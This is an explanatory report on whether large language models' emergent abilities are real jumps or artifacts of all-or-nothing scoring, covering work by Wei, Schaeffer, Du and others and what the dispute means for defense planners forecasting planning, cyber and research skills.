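# Emergent abilities or metric artifacts: forecasting AI skills with military uses

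## What do researchers mean when they say an AI ability emerged?

Emergent abilities are skills that large language models have at large sizes but lack at smaller ones. These models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and people use them to answer questions, write code or carry out tasks. Since about 2022, researchers have disagreed about how some of these skills develop. Some hold that models can go from failing at a task to doing it well over a short range of sizes, and that nobody could have predicted from the smaller models when this would happen. Others hold that the skill improved gradually as models grew, but the tests hid the improvement.

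Whether AI skills grow smoothly or jump matters to defense planners because they buy equipment and train people years ahead. They can forecast smooth growth by extending the past trend, but this method may miss a jump. Three kinds of skill matter most here. Planning means ordering many steps toward a goal under constraints, which a military staff could use to draft and compare courses of action or to route supplies. Cyber skill means finding weaknesses in software and networks and then exploiting or fixing them. A cyber unit could use it to repair its own systems before an enemy breaks in. Research skill means doing science and engineering, such as developing a better propellant for a missile. How fast armed forces adopt a model is a separate question from what it can do.

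### Loss, scale and scores

Models process text as tokens, which are short chunks of characters. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, put the average token at about 0.7 of a word for GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind much of the early evidence. At each position in a text the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the average penalty for the probability it gave to the token that actually came:

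$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $p_t$ is the probability the model gave the correct token at position $t$. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and the loss rises to 2.30 if that probability is one tenth. A lower loss is better, and a small improvement in the probabilities always produces a small improvement in the loss.

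Scale is the size of a training run, usually measured by training compute. Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic additions and multiplications that the chips perform. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule of thumb that training takes about six FLOP per token for each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

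The same paper made the case that loss follows scale in a regular way. Kaplan and his coauthors trained models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and fitted a power law to the results:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

where $C$ is compute, spent as efficiently as possible, and $C_c$ is a fitted constant. The exponent is small, so progress is expensive. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent. But the curve held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and on a graph with logarithmic axes it is a straight line that anyone can extend with a ruler. Researchers call such a fitted curve a scaling law. The word "law" is generous. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, adds a floor below which the loss will not fall, and warns that the slope differs from one regime to another, so that the law is a local fit and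 not a theorem.

People care less about a model's loss than about its downstream scores, meaning results on tasks that are useful in themselves or stand in for useful ones. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks, and a metric is the rule that turns the model's answers into a number. Many metrics are all-or-nothing, so a nearly right sum earns zero. On a multiple-choice test, random guessing scores about 25 percent with four options and 50 percent with two. A model's score can stay at this chance level for a long time while its loss keeps falling.

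### Two claims in one word

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the definition that most later work uses. They count an ability as emergent when it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and they add that extrapolating a scaling law from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a graph of score against scale, the score stays near chance up to some threshold and then climbs well above chance. They compare this to a phase transition in physics, such as water turning to ice, and trace the idea to a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, "More Is Different".

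Taken literally, the short definition covers too much. A skill that improved by a hair with every increase in size would also be absent in small models and present in large ones. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer that the one-sentence definition leaves out both suddenness and unpredictability, although the paper's claims depend on both. The two properties have acquired names of their own. *Sharpness* is the claim that the change is abrupt. *Unpredictability* is the claim that nobody could have foreseen when it would come. (*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) traces this pair of words to a 2023 paper by Rogers and Luccioni, who list it beside looser meanings of "emergent", such as any skill that a model has without explicit training for it.)

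Sharpness and unpredictability can occur separately. Water freezes abruptly but at a known temperature, so a sharp change can be predictable. Progress can also surprise people without a sudden jump in performance. CSET describes forecasting contests that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, has run with real money at stake. In 2021 the forecasters badly underestimated how language models would score on certain tasks a year later. Their 2022 forecasts for 2023 came much closer. Forecasters can miss like that because performance jumped or because they misjudged the rate of improvement, and the error alone doesn't show which.

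The definition by Wei and his coauthors also says that the abilities are absent in small models and "thus" cannot be predicted by extrapolation, an inference that deserves some suspicion. It holds only for extrapolation from the same scores, which stay flat at zero in small models and so show no trend to extend. Some other measurement of the same small models might still help predict the ability, and much of the later research is a search for one.

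Some scientists reject this use of the word. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that a system has emergent properties when a new and simpler description of it becomes possible, as when an engineer describes water by its pressure and flow without tracking molecules. In the study of complex systems, they argue, emergence has little to do with surprise or with jumps in a score. By that standard, a benchmark curve, sharp or smooth, doesn't show emergence unless someone also finds a corresponding reorganization inside the neural network. This may well be the better use of the word, but forecasters can mostly set it aside, because an adversary's model that breaks into a computer network is a problem whatever is going on inside the model.

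### The evidence of 2022

Arithmetic is the standard example. Wei and colleagues looked at a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 benchmarks. The models saw two worked examples in the prompt and got no further training. Scores for GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute and then rose at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Scores for LaMDA, a family of Google models, did the same at about $10^{23}$ FLOP.

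In the original GPT-3 results, accuracy on arithmetic rose steeply with model size. Brown and colleagues set 2,000 problems of each type and required exact answers. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) report that accuracy on three-digit addition was 1 percent with 6 billion parameters, 8 percent with 13 billion and 80 percent with 175 billion. Memorization does not explain the rise. Brown's team found 17 of the 2,000 addition problems when they searched the training text, and the model often erred by failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

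Wei and colleagues list many more cases, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam over 57 subjects from history to law, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. But each model family contains only a handful of models, with wide gaps in compute between them. The table below uses compute figures from Wei and colleagues, and the last column comes from dividing those figures.

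| Test | Model family | Next smaller model (FLOP) | First model to rise (FLOP) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit arithmetic | GPT-3 | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.3 × 10²² | 2 times |
| Three-digit arithmetic | LaMDA | 2.3 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10²³ | 5 times |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 2.9 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9 times |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 3.1 × 10²³ | 14 times |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher | 1.3 × 10²² | 5.5 × 10²³ | 43 times |
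| MMLU | Chinchilla | 8.5 × 10²¹ | 5.6 × 10²³ | 66 times |

DeepMind's Chinchilla models scored at chance on MMLU with one amount of compute and did well with 66 times as much, but the family has no model in between. Performance could have risen suddenly or gradually across that gap, and two points aren't enough to tell which. Even for GPT-3's arithmetic, where the first rise came between two models close in scale, most of the improvement (from 8 to 80 percent) falls in the fourteenfold gap between the two largest models. So the 2022 data show convincingly that abilities were absent at one scale and present at another, but they are weaker evidence that the change was sharp.

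Most tasks did not behave this way. Two of the coauthors sorted all 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand, and they concede that the line between "near random" and "above random" involves judgment. They classified 58 tasks as improving smoothly and 25 as emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA. Another 40 fitted no category, often because the test had too few questions. On the remaining 87, scores either first rose with PaLM, Google's larger successor to LaMDA, or stayed flat for every model. No type of task stood out as especially prone to jumps. Arithmetic, a prominent example of emergence, had a fairly low share of emergent tasks, and several versions of simple arithmetic improved smoothly.

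The flat tasks are the ones relevant to military skills. Models of every size made no progress on a large fraction of the tasks tagged "computer code" and "multi-step", which are about the closest BIG-Bench comes to cyber work and planning. Wei and colleagues called the flat tasks prime candidates for future emergence. That was a sensible guess, but their curves could not be used to predict when those abilities would emerge.

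### Word in Context, a barrier that was not one

GPT-3's results on the Word in Context test show how an expert explanation for a model's failure can mislead. In this test, a model reads two sentences containing the same word and decides whether the word has the same meaning in both. Guessing gets 50 percent, and GPT-3 scored 49.4 percent on the test set, even with 32 worked examples in the prompt. Brown's team tried several phrasings without success. GPT-3 was also weak on other tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text.

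Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3's design might explain the problem. GPT-3 reads from left to right and trains only on predicting the next token. Other models read in both directions or train by restoring damaged text, and the literature suggested that they did better on tasks that required looking back and comparing. Brown and colleagues proposed building a bidirectional model at GPT-3's size. The suggestion was cautious and reasonable, but a reader in 2020 could easily have concluded from it that more scale would not fix the problem.

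The version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters, trained with about as much compute as GPT-3, still performed at chance. The version with 540 billion parameters, trained with about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, performed above chance. It was the same left-to-right kind of model, without the change that Brown's team had suggested. Wei and colleagues present this as their historical example of scale producing an ability that informed people thought might require a redesign.

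The PaLM example is good, but results from another model complicate it. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports results for a model with nearly as many parameters as the large PaLM. The model scored 51.3 percent when given one worked example, against 48.6 for GPT-3, and 58.5 when given several, against 55.3. It had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and scored about three points higher, which looks more like gradual improvement than a threshold and means that parameter count alone does not explain PaLM's success. The PaLM example still supports the narrower conclusion that a flat curve, even with a plausible explanation for it, was not good evidence that the ability was out of reach.

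### What goes on the horizontal axis

Any claim about a jump is a claim about a graph, and researchers draw the graph in three ways.

The first puts scale on the horizontal axis and compares models within one family. Wei and colleagues mostly took this approach. It is the cleanest comparison, because the GPT-3 models all trained on the same number of tokens and differ mainly in size.

The second follows a single training run. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, and researchers can test each copy. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment of this type by Du and colleagues, who found that scores on some benchmarks stayed near chance until the model's loss dropped below a particular value. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) expresses hope that developers might one day use such loss thresholds to predict when an ability like strategic planning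 is about to appear during training. This would be useful to the company training the model but of little use to a ministry with no access to the training run.

The third axis is calendar time, with the best score by any model plotted against the date. Most of the dispute about emergence concerns the first two axes, but defense forecasters need this one. Results from the other two do not carry over directly, because compute, data quality and the skill of the people doing the training all improve from year to year. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while larger models from the GPT-3 and LaMDA families, trained with more compute, did not. Following written instructions first seemed to require 68 billion parameters, but other teams soon got similar behavior from a model with 11 billion, and then from one with 1.3 billion. When the scale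 threshold falls like this, an ability can spread to countries and groups that could never afford the largest training runs. CSET adds that people find simple tricks after training, such as asking a model to work step by step, that raise its scores with no new training.

Whether an ability seems to emerge sharply also depends on whether its rise is measured against compute or time. If a score climbs from near the minimum to near the maximum over a fourteenfold increase in compute, and the largest training runs grow fivefold each year, the climb takes just under 20 months. A researcher plotting the score against compute might call that gradual, but it is very fast for a military service that needs ten years to field a new system. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that overall performance improves predictably with scale, but that it is hard to predict when a specific capability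 will appear. Researchers have since tried to build a measure better suited to forecasting, which tracks over time how long a task models can complete.

### The objection in the original paper

Wei and colleagues warn in their paper that an exact-match metric "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence", and that the same could hold for reasoning problems where only the final answer earns credit. Popular accounts sometimes wrongly suggest that they overlooked the role of scoring and that others exposed the mistake.

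"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" plots the loss on the correct answers beside the ordinary score for six BIG-Bench tasks described as emergent. In all six, the loss improved with scale among the small models, but the score stayed near the floor and did not reflect this improvement. On the multiple-choice tasks, the probabilities of the right and wrong options first moved together, then diverged at about the scale where accuracy began to rise sharply.

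The researchers still thought the objection was incomplete, partly because jumps also appear on multiple-choice tests, where there is no long answer in which small errors can pile up. They also rescored three of the tasks that require a written answer, using metrics that give partial credit, and the jump remained. Knowing that the loss improves even while the score stays flat also did not let them predict the scale at which the score would rise, which is what a forecaster wants to know.

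The first of these replies has a weakness, because multiple-choice accuracy is also all-or-nothing. The model gets full credit if the right option comes out even slightly ahead and no credit otherwise, so a smooth drift in the probabilities could still produce a sudden change in the score. The third reply is harder to rebut, and it concerns unpredictability more than sharpness. A year later, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford developed the scoring objection into a full mathematical argument and claimed that it accounts for most of the reported jumps.

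## How can the way a test is scored make steady progress look like a jump?

A test can make steady progress look like a jump if it gives no credit until an answer is completely right. Such a jump is a metric artifact, meaning that the scoring rule produces it while the model's underlying behavior changes smoothly. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) supports this explanation with some short algebra and three sets of tests.

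### From a falling loss to a sudden score

Take a family of models that differ in their number of parameters, $N$, and suppose that the loss on each token of the correct answer falls as a power law:

$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{c}{N}\right)^{a}$$

Here $c$ and $a$ are positive constants. Schaeffer and his coauthors use a power law only for illustration, and other smooth declines would serve. Undoing the logarithm in the loss gives back the probability of getting that token right:

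$$p(N) = e^{-\ell(N)}$$

As the models grow, $p$ climbs smoothly toward 1. Now suppose that the answer is $L$ tokens long and that the test gives credit only when all of them are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the probabilities multiply:

$$\text{exact-match accuracy} \approx p^{L}$$

A researcher could instead count the wrong tokens in each answer. The expected number is

$$\text{wrong tokens} \approx L(1-p)$$

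The two formulas describe the same model, but they give very different pictures of its progress. For an answer of five tokens:

| Chance of getting one token right | Exact-match accuracy | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |

Between the first two rows, the model makes 1.5 fewer errors per answer, and its accuracy rises from about zero to 3 percent. Between the second and third, it makes two fewer errors per answer, and accuracy rises to 59 percent, even though nothing special happened to the model at that point.

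Longer answers delay the rise in accuracy. Combining the formulas shows that an answer of $L$ tokens needs $L^{1/a}$ times as many parameters as a one-token answer to reach the same accuracy. On a logarithmic axis of parameter count, the curve shifts right without changing shape, so more of the small models fall on its flat left end. Some of the effect appears even with one-token answers. Miranda points out in an AIhub interview, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), that accuracy at $L = 1$ is already an exponential function of the loss.

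Multiple-choice tests need a different version of the argument, because the answer is a single letter. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the general case, in which the model's underlying score varies continuously but the test records a success only when that score passes a threshold. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares this to an athlete whose jump height grows gradually with training but whose chance of clearing a one-meter hurdle goes up suddenly.

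The hurdle analogy works well for one question. But a benchmark can have hundreds of questions, and if their thresholds differ, the number answered correctly will rise gradually. The average score jumps only if many questions cross their thresholds at about the same scale, and the scoring rule doesn't explain why they would. The algebra is therefore more convincing for written answers than for multiple choice.

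### Scores too small to see

The top row of the table shows a second problem. A model that gets each token right one time in five will get a whole five-token answer right about once in 3,100 attempts. On a test of 100 questions, it will score zero about 97 percent of the time. On a plot, it will then look the same as a model with no ability at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues call this a lack of resolution. The smallest score above zero that a test can show is one divided by the number of questions. All-or-nothing metrics are affected most because they lower the score that the test has to detect. If the same 100 questions were scored by token, the model would get about 100 of the 500 answer tokens right, which is easily enough to measure.

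One remedy is to ask more questions, and another is to allow more tries at each one. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) proposes a method called PassUntil, in which the model keeps answering the same question until one or two of its answers pass. The number of tries gives an estimate of the success rate, however small. The weak model above would need some 3,000 tries per question, which takes a lot of computation but is possible. The method helps less where random guesses often succeed, because lucky answers can hide the small models' real gains.

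### What Schaeffer and colleagues tested

The first tests used four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Schaeffer's team kept the outputs fixed and changed only the scoring. Under exact match, the models showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits. The team then used token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. By this measure, the same outputs improved gradually with model size.

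Next the researchers went back to exact match and generated many more problems. Every model, including the smallest, now scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as $p^L$ predicts. This second experiment is more persuasive than the first because the researchers found traces of the ability using the same metric that had seemed to show its absence.

Schaeffer's paper has drawn criticism. Berti and colleagues note that its graph of the larger test uses a logarithmic vertical axis, unlike the graph that shows the jump. On the longer answers, accuracy still goes from under 10 percent to nearly 100 percent at the largest model, and they ask why that should not count as a jump. They also object that the paper claims a qualitative match between the formula and the data without error bounds or statistical tests. The logarithmic axis is the right one for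 finding a trend to extend, but the linear axis better reflects the change a user of the model would experience. The largest model is also 26 times the size of the next largest, so neither Schaeffer's data nor the 2022 data can show whether progress between those sizes was smooth or sharp.

The second set of tests used published results on BIG-Bench, on the premise that if emergence belonged to the models, it should appear under any sensible metric. The tests used an *emergence score*, which divides the total change in performance across a model family by the typical change from one model to the next. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. Exact string match and multiple-choice grade, which both score answers as all-or-nothing, accounted for more than 92 percent of the cases in a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had annotated by hand.

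How striking this is depends partly on how widely the benchmark uses those two metrics, since a common metric will appear in most cases of any kind. Berti and colleagues also object to the cutoff, which they give as an emergence score of 100. Four models that scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would get an emergence score of only 8.5, though most people would call the last step a jump. Schaeffer's team separately points out that a few jumps would probably occur by chance, because BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and 10 model families, or some 88,000 possible combinations (the paper says about a million, apparently by mistake).

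In the same part of the study, the researchers rescored LaMDA's outputs, which BIG-Bench makes public, on multiple-choice tasks where the model's performance seemed to jump. They used the Brier score, which squares the gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer, and the jumps disappeared. However, the sample is small. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) counts four tasks, and Berti and colleagues point out that one of them, on Swahili proverbs, showed no jump under the original scoring either.

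In the third set of tests, the researchers tried to produce emergent abilities in image models, where to their knowledge nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress photographs and reconstruct them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, an ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Other networks learned to recognize handwritten characters and digits, and their accuracy improved steadily. When the researchers gave credit only if a network classified a whole group of images correctly, the scores again showed a jump.

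The image experiments are the best controlled of the three because the researchers changed only one thing. They show that a scoring rule alone can produce a jump, but not that it produced the jumps in language models.

### Are token errors independent?

The formula $p^L$ assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit in a footnote is untrue. How much this matters depends on how the errors cluster. If a model always got either all five tokens right or all five wrong, its exact-match accuracy would equal $p$, and the metric would cause no distortion. When $p$ is 0.5, exact-match accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 50 percent, even though the average number of wrong tokens stays the same. Independence gives 3 percent, near the bottom of that range.

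Real arithmetic errors cluster. *Tokenization counts* (2024) found that, in most conditions, the great majority of GPT-3.5's addition errors were off by one in the last digit of a token. A token can hold several digits, so $L$ is not the number of digits, and a five-digit answer may be two tokens long.

More recent models break the formula more plainly. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave about 200,000 prompts to two Gemini 2.5 models and DeepSeek R1, on eight repetitive tasks such as adding numbers and reversing lists. A constant, independent error rate did not fit the results well. Their own formula assumes that small inaccuracies build up together across the text until they cross a threshold. It has two parameters, a noise rate $r$ and the number $q$ of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When $q$ is 2, it reduces to

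$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - e^{-1/(r c^2)}$$

where $c$ is the length of the task. The difference can be large. Suppose that a model is right 90 percent of the time on tasks of length 10. At length 50, independent errors would leave it right 59 percent of the time, and the formula by Raju and Netrapalli only 9 percent.

Predictions that use $p^L$ to get from short answers to long ones could therefore be badly wrong in either direction. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that in most text only a few key tokens carry much risk of error. If every token has a 1 percent error rate, a 100-token answer is correct 37 percent of the time. If only ten tokens carry that risk and the rest almost none, the figure is 90 percent. This pattern probably fits essays better than arithmetic, where every digit matters.

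The jump is still not evidence of an abrupt change inside the model. Under Raju and Netrapalli's formula, a noise rate that shrinks smoothly still takes an all-or-nothing score from near zero to near one. Schaeffer's qualitative point therefore holds even if errors are not independent, unless they cluster almost perfectly, though the exact shape of his curve would change.

### Is the smoother metric measuring the same skill?

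Token edit distance is a strange way to grade arithmetic because it ignores the size of an error. Berti and colleagues use the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724 as an example. If each digit is a token, the answers 2724 and 9725 are both one edit from correct, though the first is off by 7,000 and the second by 1. A model can also reduce its edit distance by learning that the answer should have four digits, without learning to add.

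Edit distance gives partial credit for wrong answers, which Miranda fairly defends by pointing out that teachers do the same, for instance when a pupil forgets to carry a one. But it gives the same credit for a forgotten carry as for a random wrong digit. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, checked the metric on another BIG-Bench task, unscrambling words, and found that it correlated poorly with exact match and hardly separated easy questions from hard ones. Edit distance scores improved steadily among the small models and then went flat, so a forecaster following them would have learned little about when the models would start to get words right.

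The Brier score can improve even when a model has learned nothing about the questions, as *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* describes. Suppose that a test has four options and that the right answers are spread evenly among them. A model that always gives the first option 70 percent and the others 10 percent each gets an average Brier score of 1.02, where lower is better. A model that always gives every option 25 percent gets 0.75. Both models are guessing, with an accuracy of 25 percent. Wei and colleagues observed that larger models gave less extreme probabilities on such tests, so part of the smooth improvement in the small models may come from less extreme guesses rather than from knowing more of the answers.

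Critics of Schaeffer's argument also have a problem with their choice of metrics. Wei and colleagues still saw jumps under partial-credit metrics, but Schaeffer's team shows that two of these, BLEU and ROUGE, can themselves make steady progress look like a jump. BLEU usually compares sequences of one to four words in two texts and multiplies the results for each length together. The three-word sentence "hello there general" therefore scores zero even against an identical copy, because it contains no four-word sequence. In simulations, a small rise in the error rate per token made both metrics drop steeply. This weakens the 2022 evidence but doesn't overturn it, because Wei and colleagues also saw the jumps with BLEURT, which uses a trained model to judge similarity.

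### Could anyone have seen it coming?

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a post on his website, Jason Wei accepts that some tasks improve smoothly under a softer metric. His first reply is that people want exact match. The answer to 15 + 23 is 38, and he argues that giving credit for 37 is arbitrary. He is right about grading, and Schaeffer's team concedes that the best metric depends on what people value. But his point does less to settle the dispute over forecasting, because a planner can use a smoother measure to predict exact-match scores.

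Wei's strongest reply is that he had seen no substantial evidence that any smooth measure could predict when the important score would rise, though he writes that such a measure would matter a great deal. Schaeffer and colleagues mostly chose their metrics after the jumps were known, and a smooth curve found afterward doesn't show that a jump could have been predicted. Barak adds that people often can't break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until a model has solved it. Even an exact prediction of the next model's loss might not reveal which new tasks it will solve.

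GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 1 percent at 6.7 billion parameters to 8 percent at 13 billion and 80 percent at 175 billion. These results allow a rough check of Schaeffer's formula, under which the total loss on the answer is minus the logarithm of accuracy. That loss is 4.6 at 6.7 billion parameters and 2.5 at 13 billion. A power law through those two points has an exponent of about 0.9 and predicts an accuracy of 79 percent at 175 billion parameters.

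The agreement is remarkable for such a simple formula, but it covers only one task, and the answer was already known. The prediction is also sensitive to rounding. If the smallest model's true score was 0.5 or 1.5 percent, the prediction becomes 87 or 71 percent. The test must also be big enough to measure a score of 1 percent, which meant about 20 correct answers on the original 2,000 problems but would have meant about one on a test of 100. The general scaling law would not have helped, because the loss on ordinary text falls with an exponent of about 0.05, and the loss on these sums fell far faster. A forecaster could have found that out only by measuring the loss on the sums themselves.

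Wei also answers critics who say the jump comes from the logarithmic horizontal axis. He replies that GPT-3's arithmetic performance still rises sharply between 7 and 13 billion parameters on a linear axis, and that developers increase model size by multiples anyway. He is right about this, and Schaeffer's argument doesn't depend on the objection.

Others say that a jump would look continuous if researchers tested enough model sizes in between. Wei grants that it might, but says that the curve would still be flat up to some size and then rise, and that nobody could predict the rise from the flat part. For written answers, the best response is that the flat part may actually slope, as larger tests showed for GPT-3's arithmetic. On multiple-choice tests this response often fails, because a small model's true accuracy may be 25 percent, and more questions will only confirm it.

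His favorite examples are tasks on which models get worse with size before suddenly improving, and he doubts that any change of metric would make these predictable. Wu and Lo offer the best answer so far. They tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted the questions by difficulty. On the hard questions, performance fell and then rose. For example, when asked where heat "doesn't flow", small models tended to choose an answer that would be right without the "doesn't". On the easy questions, performance rose, dipped and rose again. The two patterns roughly canceled out, so the average looked flat. Wu and Lo fitted them separately, using only models below the jump, and predicted the later rise on three benchmarks better than a standard S-shaped curve did. But they chose the shapes of their curves knowing what the data looked like, and some other shapes gave poor forecasts.

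Wei's remaining example is step-by-step prompting, which lowers small models' scores on some problems and raises those of large ones. This reversal can also happen without a jump in ability. Writing out the steps helps only once a model is reliable enough at each one, so the score curves with and without step-by-step prompting could both be smooth and still cross.

He also warns that smoothness on some tasks doesn't imply smoothness on all, pointing out that even the loss has a large kink when models convert the symbols of the International Phonetic Alphabet into ordinary spelling. Schaeffer and colleagues write that language models may well have emergent abilities, and that their claim covers only some of those reported so far. Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) quotes Schaeffer making a broader claim about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical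 system with human-level ability in every area: "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." His experiments don't support a claim that broad. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all, since other researchers have found sharp changes in continuous metrics as well.

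## Do some jumps remain when the scoring is continuous?

Some jumps remain, at least in small models. Several teams have trained or retrained models, scored them with continuous metrics and still found abilities that stayed at chance for a long time and then rose sharply. A continuous metric changes only slightly when the model's probabilities change slightly, so all-or-nothing scoring can't have caused these jumps. It is less clear how much a forecaster can learn from these cases, because they involve fairly simple skills in models far smaller than today's best.

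### A threshold in the loss

For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues at the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University trained more than 30 models from scratch. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. The team saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens, tested the copies on 12 benchmarks and plotted each copy's scores against its loss. This gave roughly 200 points per benchmark, compared with a handful in the 2022 studies.

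On eight of the benchmarks, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four they stayed at chance until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, and only then began to rise. The four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Du's team sums up the pattern in a formula:

$$\text{score above chance} = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

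Here $L$ is the loss, $\eta$ is the threshold and $f$ rises as the loss falls. Nothing in the formula requires a jump at the threshold. Berti and colleagues call the improvement abrupt, but the paper itself reports that scores climbed gradually once the loss was below 2.2. The slope of the curve changes suddenly at the threshold, so a forecast that extends the flat part will be wrong, but after that point there is a trend to follow.

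To check whether the scoring was responsible, the team rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. One was the probability that the model gave to the right option. This is a good test because the right answers are spread evenly over four options, so a model that ignores the question will average exactly 25 percent, whether it spreads its probability over all four or puts it all on the first. This measure began to rise at the same threshold as accuracy. A shortage of questions can't explain the flat part on MMLU either, because the test has 14,042, which puts the random error in accuracy at about 0.4 percentage points.

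The other metric, the Brier score, did improve before the threshold, much as Schaeffer's argument would predict. But until they reached the threshold, the models did no better than 0.75, the score for giving every option the same probability. Du and colleagues also compare scores with blind guessing on the four LaMDA tasks where Schaeffer's team had made jumps disappear. If Schaeffer's team divided each score by the number of options, as Du's team suspects, blind guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.25 depending on the task, and only the largest LaMDA model beat it. The smooth curves would then mostly show models getting better at guessing.

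The evidence from the two GSM8K benchmarks is weaker. Du's team scored them only by exact match, and the problems take several steps to solve, so the choice of metric could still explain the jumps.

### Why the choice of loss matters

Du and Schaeffer mean different things by "loss". Schaeffer's algebra starts from the loss on the correct answer and assumes that it falls smoothly as models grow. Du's horizontal axis is the training loss, averaged over every token of every document. Du and colleagues point out that the two losses needn't move together, since some documents are much harder to predict than others.

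Schaeffer's derivation assumes that the underlying ability improves smoothly, and Du's MMLU results cast doubt on that. The training loss fell steadily, but the models got no better at telling right options from wrong ones. The smooth improvement seems to be missing there, and changing the metric can't produce it.

Loss also allows a fairer comparison between models than size does. A small model trained for a long time can overtake a large one trained briefly, as when LLaMA-13B, an open model from Meta, beat the much larger GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute. On a graph of score against size, that looks like an exception. In Du's experiments, models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores. If the number of training tokens is fixed, a threshold in loss also implies a threshold in size:

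$$N \ge N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

In this formula, $N$ is the number of parameters, $L_\infty$ is the floor that the loss can't go below, and $N_0$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. The exponent makes the required size very sensitive to the threshold. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, a threshold half as far above the floor would require a model 1,024 times as large.

Du's team trained 28 smaller models, with up to 6 billion parameters, on up to 500 billion tokens. All of them stayed close to chance on the four late benchmarks, so their scores would have given no warning of the later gains.

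A forecaster also can't apply the figure of 2.2 to another developer's models, because the loss depends on the training text and on how the model splits it into tokens. Even models with equal loss can perform differently. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models matched in perplexity, another way of stating the loss, but performed very differently on downstream tasks.

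### Training the same model hundreds of times

Most scaling studies train one model of each size. But training starts from random numbers set by a seed, and a different seed can lead to a different result. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained the same small models repeatedly to measure how much the results vary.

In the main experiment, 200 models of each size learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, writing the answers backward and using markers to keep track of position. They then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, one of runs that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and one of runs that hadn't.

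Exact match could have created the clusters, so the researchers also used a continuous error score. For each problem they took the highest loss on any single token of the answer, and then they averaged over all problems:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \max_i \, \ell_i(x)$$

where $X$ is the set of test problems and $\ell_i(x)$ is the loss on token $i$ of problem $x$. The two clusters were still there.

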